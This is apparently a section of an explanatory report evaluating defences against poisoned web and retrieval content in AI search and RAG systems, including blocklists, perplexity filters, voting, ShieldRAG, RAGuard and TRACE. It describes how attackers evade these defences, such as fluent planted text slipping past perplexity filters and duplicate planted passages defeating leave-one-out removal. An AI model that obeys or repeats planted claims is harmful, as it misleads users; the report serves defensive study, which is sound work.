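An operator can drop all user-generated content from the search results. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM with their 176 questions, blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking these sites stops any attack that relies on them.

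| | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words per report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the score fell by only 0.04, which is 1% of the scale's range, and they give no margin of error. They argue that the score misses much of the loss. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and its grades mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes, so a fluent report could score well without the forum tip that the user needed.

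This is a reasonable criticism of the measure, but neither it nor the experiment shows whether blocking makes the reports much less useful. A better test would check whether the advice works, for instance by having people follow the reports' instructions for cancelling Xfinity. Co-STORM also didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so a system that did might lose less. OpenAI Deep Research cited almost no user-generated pages for the same questions, so a commercial product can perhaps manage without them.

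Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on most of the sites that AI search cites most often, so a blocklist of eight sites is far too short. A longer list would remove more honest advice and still miss a page on the attacker's own domain.

Some defences rank sources by reputation instead of blocking them. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to its retrieval score, and ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a majority of passages that agree with one another and considers how reliable their sources are. Ranking by reputation should work against a new website that has none. It could help an attacker who puts a false sentence into a Wikipedia article, because the sentence would benefit from Wikipedia's reputation.

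### Filters for unusual wording

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text d of n words,

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log Pr[wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁] )

where wᵢ is the i-th word. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely ones. Random strings of words score in the hundreds, so a filter can discard any passage above some limit.

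Qian set the limit at 50. Genuine passages from Natural Questions scored 28.4 on average, and about 95% scored below the limit. The filter caught 94.2% of the passages from Joint-GCG, an attack that optimizes its wording against both the retriever and the answering model without keeping it readable. It caught only 8.7% of the passages from Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, which discards any draft that scores above 50. The second result therefore tested the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

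An attacker who has a language model write ordinary sentences can evade a predictability filter without knowing about it. Zhang and colleagues used three measures of predictability to compare 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of the same length. They report the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. The three measures scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

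The planted snippets were more predictable than the genuine ones, so even these weak scores come from treating fluent text as suspicious. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would tend to remove real users' comments, with their slang and typing errors, and keep the advertisement. Discarding low-perplexity text instead would penalize people who write well.

An operator could instead have a language model judge whether each snippet was planted. Zhang and colleagues calculate that screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the agents' model calls, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%. They don't report how many planted snippets this would catch. A smaller classifier would need less computation, but training it would require a labelled dataset, which doesn't exist yet, and it would remove any genuine recommendations it mistook for planted ones.

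### Detectors of machine-written text

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* tested a detector for machine-written text. The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on 12,000 passages retrieved for Natural Questions, some written by GPT-3.5, and tested it on another 3,000. They also trained a second version on a different collection of machine-written text in the style of Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

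| Method of writing the false text | Trained on similar passages | Trained on other machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting document | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Minimal revision | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Restatement | 99.8 | 52.6 |

The second column is closer to an operator's situation, since nobody knows in advance which model an attacker will use or how. The researchers had even chosen the unfamiliar training text to match the planted passages in genre, topic and length. Minimal revisions were the hardest to detect in both tests, probably because a person had written most of each passage.

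These detectors are three years old, and newer ones such as Pangram seem to raise few false alarms on long texts. But even a perfect detector of machine writing wouldn't detect falsehood. Machine-written text is now on so many web pages that filtering it out would discard a huge number of accurate pages, and would still let through a false claim about lead that a person had typed.

### Warnings and votes

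If the planted passage gets past the filters, the operator can still change how the model uses it. The 2023 study tested a prompt sentence warning GPT-3.5 that a few passages might be misleading. It also tested "divide-and-vote", which splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and returns the most common answer. The figures are the percentages of questions from the Natural Questions dataset answered correctly.

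| Planted text | No defence | Warning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting document | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Minimal revision | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| Restatement | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |

Without planted text, the system had answered 37.1% of questions correctly. The warning improved accuracy in one case, reduced it in another and made no difference in a third. A current model might use a warning better than GPT-3.5 did, but it would still have no information about which passage to distrust. Voting improved accuracy in every case but never restored it to the original level, and it requires more computation as the number of groups rises.

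Voting works because a planted passage can affect only the answer from its own group. Suppose a system retrieves five passages about the Veldry and answers from each one separately, ignoring any that don't mention lead.

| Retrieved passages | Votes for "removes lead" | Votes for "does not" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted, four accurate test reports | 1 | 4 | Correct |
| Three planted, two accurate test reports | 3 | 2 | False |
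| One planted, one accurate report, three about price | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| One planted, four about price | 1 | 0 | False |

In the last row, a single planted passage wins the vote against four others because those contain nothing about lead. This probably explains much of Qian's result for voting. With one planted passage per question and five passages retrieved, answering from each passage separately reduced SilentRetrieval's success rate only from 57.5% to 38.2%, at five times the response time. Retrieving ten passages reduced it to 31.4%, at ten times the response time.

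Qian cut the success rate further, to 25.6%, by combining keyword search alongside vector search, a reranker, and voting over five passages, but responses took six times as long. An attacker who knew about the keyword search and the reranker could adapt the wording to both. This raised the success rate against those two defences from 41.5% to 44.1%, but preparing each document took 51 minutes instead of 15. Qian didn't test an attacker who adapted to the voting.

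### What a certified guarantee promises

With voting, one can prove that a limited number of planted passages cannot change the result. Suppose that, with no attack, n₁ of the separate answers support the winner and n₂ support the runner-up. A planted passage that replaces a genuine one can at most take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The winner therefore survives any c planted passages if

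n₁ − n₂ > 2c

Five accurate reports on the Veldry would give a lead of 5, enough to withstand two planted passages (5 > 4) but not three (5 < 6). The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is and even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

RobustRAG is the best-known defence of this kind. It also processes each passage on its own, but combines keywords from the answers, or the model's word-by-word predictions, instead of counting whole answers. Its certificate likewise covers only a fixed number of corrupted passages.

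An operator can't tell from the retrieved text how many passages are planted, so they have to assume a value for c. If more than c planted passages are retrieved, the guarantee no longer applies. Ten posts by one person under ten names count as ten passages. A certified answer can also be false. If the genuine passages are out of date, the certificate guarantees that the system will keep giving the outdated answer.

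RobustRAG also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In *ShieldRAG*'s experiments, it reduced GPT-4o's correct answers on HotpotQA from 81% to 43%. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents, and a model that receives one passage at a time can't combine them.

### ShieldRAG

ShieldRAG, a defence from 2026, uses the retrieved passages to decide what to look up next, and then answers from different passages. For the Veldry, it would work like this:

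1. It discards passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. A passage that opens with a copy of the question may fall into the second group.
2. It has the model answer from each remaining passage separately. One answer might be that the jug removes lead, and another that it doesn't.
3. It rewrites the question once for each answer and searches again, excluding the passages it has just used.
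4. It has the model extract the well-supported claims from the new passages, write down what it already knows about the subject, and answer from both.

The developers compared it with other defences on 100 questions from Natural Questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages. They mixed passages from three attacks, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain. TrustRAG removes clusters of very similar passages. Both TrustRAG and Astute RAG compare the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge.

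| Defence | Correct, no attack | False answers, 1 planted | False answers, 3 planted | False answers, 5 planted | Correct, 5 planted | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 22% | 41% | 64% | 30% | 1× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 40% | 58% | 29% | 3.4× |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 4% | 7% | 20% | 64% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 68% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 77% | 4.9× |

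RobustRAG helps a little against one planted passage and hardly at all against three, as expected from the voting example. ShieldRAG does best, but when the attacker plants only one to three passages, TrustRAG comes close in less than half the run time.

However, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of these questions correctly with no documents. With five planted passages per question, an operator would have done slightly better by switching retrieval off than by using ShieldRAG. The same was true on MS-MARCO (82% against 80%), while on HotpotQA the two were about equal. The three defences that did best all draw on what the model learned in training, so their results are little evidence of how they would perform on a subject missing from its training data, such as a new water filter. When the developers removed the step in which ShieldRAG's model writes down what it learned in training, false answers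 on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%.

ShieldRAG may also have performed well partly because its developers never planted more than five passages per question, which is as many as the first search returns. Excluding the passages already used could therefore remove much of the planted text before the second search. Without that exclusion, false answers rose from 5% to 19%. An attacker who planted 15 passages might have plenty left for the second search.

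The developers tested an attacker who knew the retriever and the word filter's limits. GPT-4o rewrote the planted passages to fall within those limits, with up to ten attempts per question. On HotpotQA, the share of false answers rose from 20% to 27% and correct answers fell from 56% to 51%. This attacker couldn't see the system's final answers and didn't write passages for the second round of searches. An attacker who did either would probably do better.

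### Removing one passage at a time

RAGuard, by Kumar and colleagues, has two layers. (An earlier defence with the same name filters text by perplexity.) The first layer trains the retriever to rank false rewrites of a passage below the original. The second generates an answer from all five passages, then five more answers, leaving out a different passage each time. It scores each passage i by

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

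Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much less uncertain the model becomes when the passage is removed. The constant λ, set to 0.5, controls the weight of the second term. The software removes the passage with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest.

If one passage about the Veldry were false, leaving it out might change the answer from "removes lead" to "does not remove lead". The passage would then get a high score, and the software would remove it.

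In the main test, false rewrites replaced genuine passages for 10% of the questions. The attack succeeded in 10.1% of cases without a defence, 7.2% with the trained retriever alone and 0% with the second layer. Those rates match seven, five and zero successes in 69 attempts, and zero successes in 69 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The attack was also weak even without a defence, and Kumar and colleagues haven't yet tested the defence against PoisonedRAG or an attacker who adapts to it.

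Such an attacker could plant two passages that make the same claim. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer doesn't change and neither passage gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues call their single-pass method "structurally blind" to this. They have written software that removes several passages in turn but have not published results for it.

The method can also remove the most useful passage. If only one of the five passages reports an accurate lead test, leaving it out changes the answer a great deal. With five retrieved passages, the second layer needs six model calls in addition to its other processing, though an operator who runs the model locally can process most of them together.

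### Tracing a false answer

The effects of poisoning may be hard to spot in the finished report, because one added recommendation changes little of a long text and, in practice, an operator has no clean report to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned reports with clean ones on the same question and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, where 1 means identical in meaning. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. A fairer baseline would have been two clean reports on the same question, which might be more alike than the poisoned and clean reports were.

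If a user complains about an answer, the operator can try to find the documents responsible. Tran and colleagues describe two methods for this, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which examine how highly each document ranked, how closely it matches the question, and how much it affected the answer. The operator of a company's document store can then delete the file. The operator of an AI search service can't delete a forum comment, but can block the page and discard any saved copy. Tracing comes too late for people who have already read the answer, and it happens only if someone doubts the answer.

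*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool meant to find the attacker's answer before the system gives it. TRACE calculates which words in each passage most increase or decrease the probability that the model will begin "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with those words as the expected answer, and raises an alert if the pattern persists. TRACE requires access to the model's parameters, so a business that uses a closed model through an online service can't run it.

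In tests with five planted passages per question, one setting detected more than 90% of attacks with nearly every model. A more balanced setting, tested on three models, detected 88.1% but wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean questions. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, TRACE identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about nine for RAGForensics.

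The false alarms would be a serious problem in daily use. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 0.9 true alerts and 132 false ones per 1,000 questions, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first check before a more careful one.

TRACE also can't distinguish a coordinated lie from honest agreement. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it raised false alarms 39% of the time. TRACE looks for repetition, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage. RAGuard has the opposite weakness, so the two might work better together, though TRACE's false alarms would remain.

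### When the planted page is the only source

One question in ShieldRAG's tests was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. Two planted passages gave the number as five. One genuine passage mentioned only a catchphrase from the show, and the others were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient also has the initials OC. An undefended system answered five. ShieldRAG's second search found nothing useful either, but the model had learned the right answer, four, in training.

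A model has no such knowledge of a new product. Suppose only one page mentions the Veldry jug and lead, and its claim is false. A perplexity filter has no reason to reject the page if it is fluent. The page wins a vote because no other page gives an answer. ShieldRAG may find no other evidence, and leaving the page out only shows that the answer depends on it, as it would on an accurate page. Tracing the answer identifies the page but can't establish that its claim is false. Blocking the site or catching the writer's text with a detector might still keep the page out, but neither method checks whether the jug removes lead.

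The system can still tell the user that the claim comes from a single page, or decline to answer. Chatbots seldom expressed doubt about the pages that Guerra and colleagues fabricated, so they could improve considerably. Requiring two independent sources would be stricter, but an attacker can publish a second page under another name. The requirement would also suppress true information that has only one source, such as a manufacturer's recall notice in the first hour after publication.
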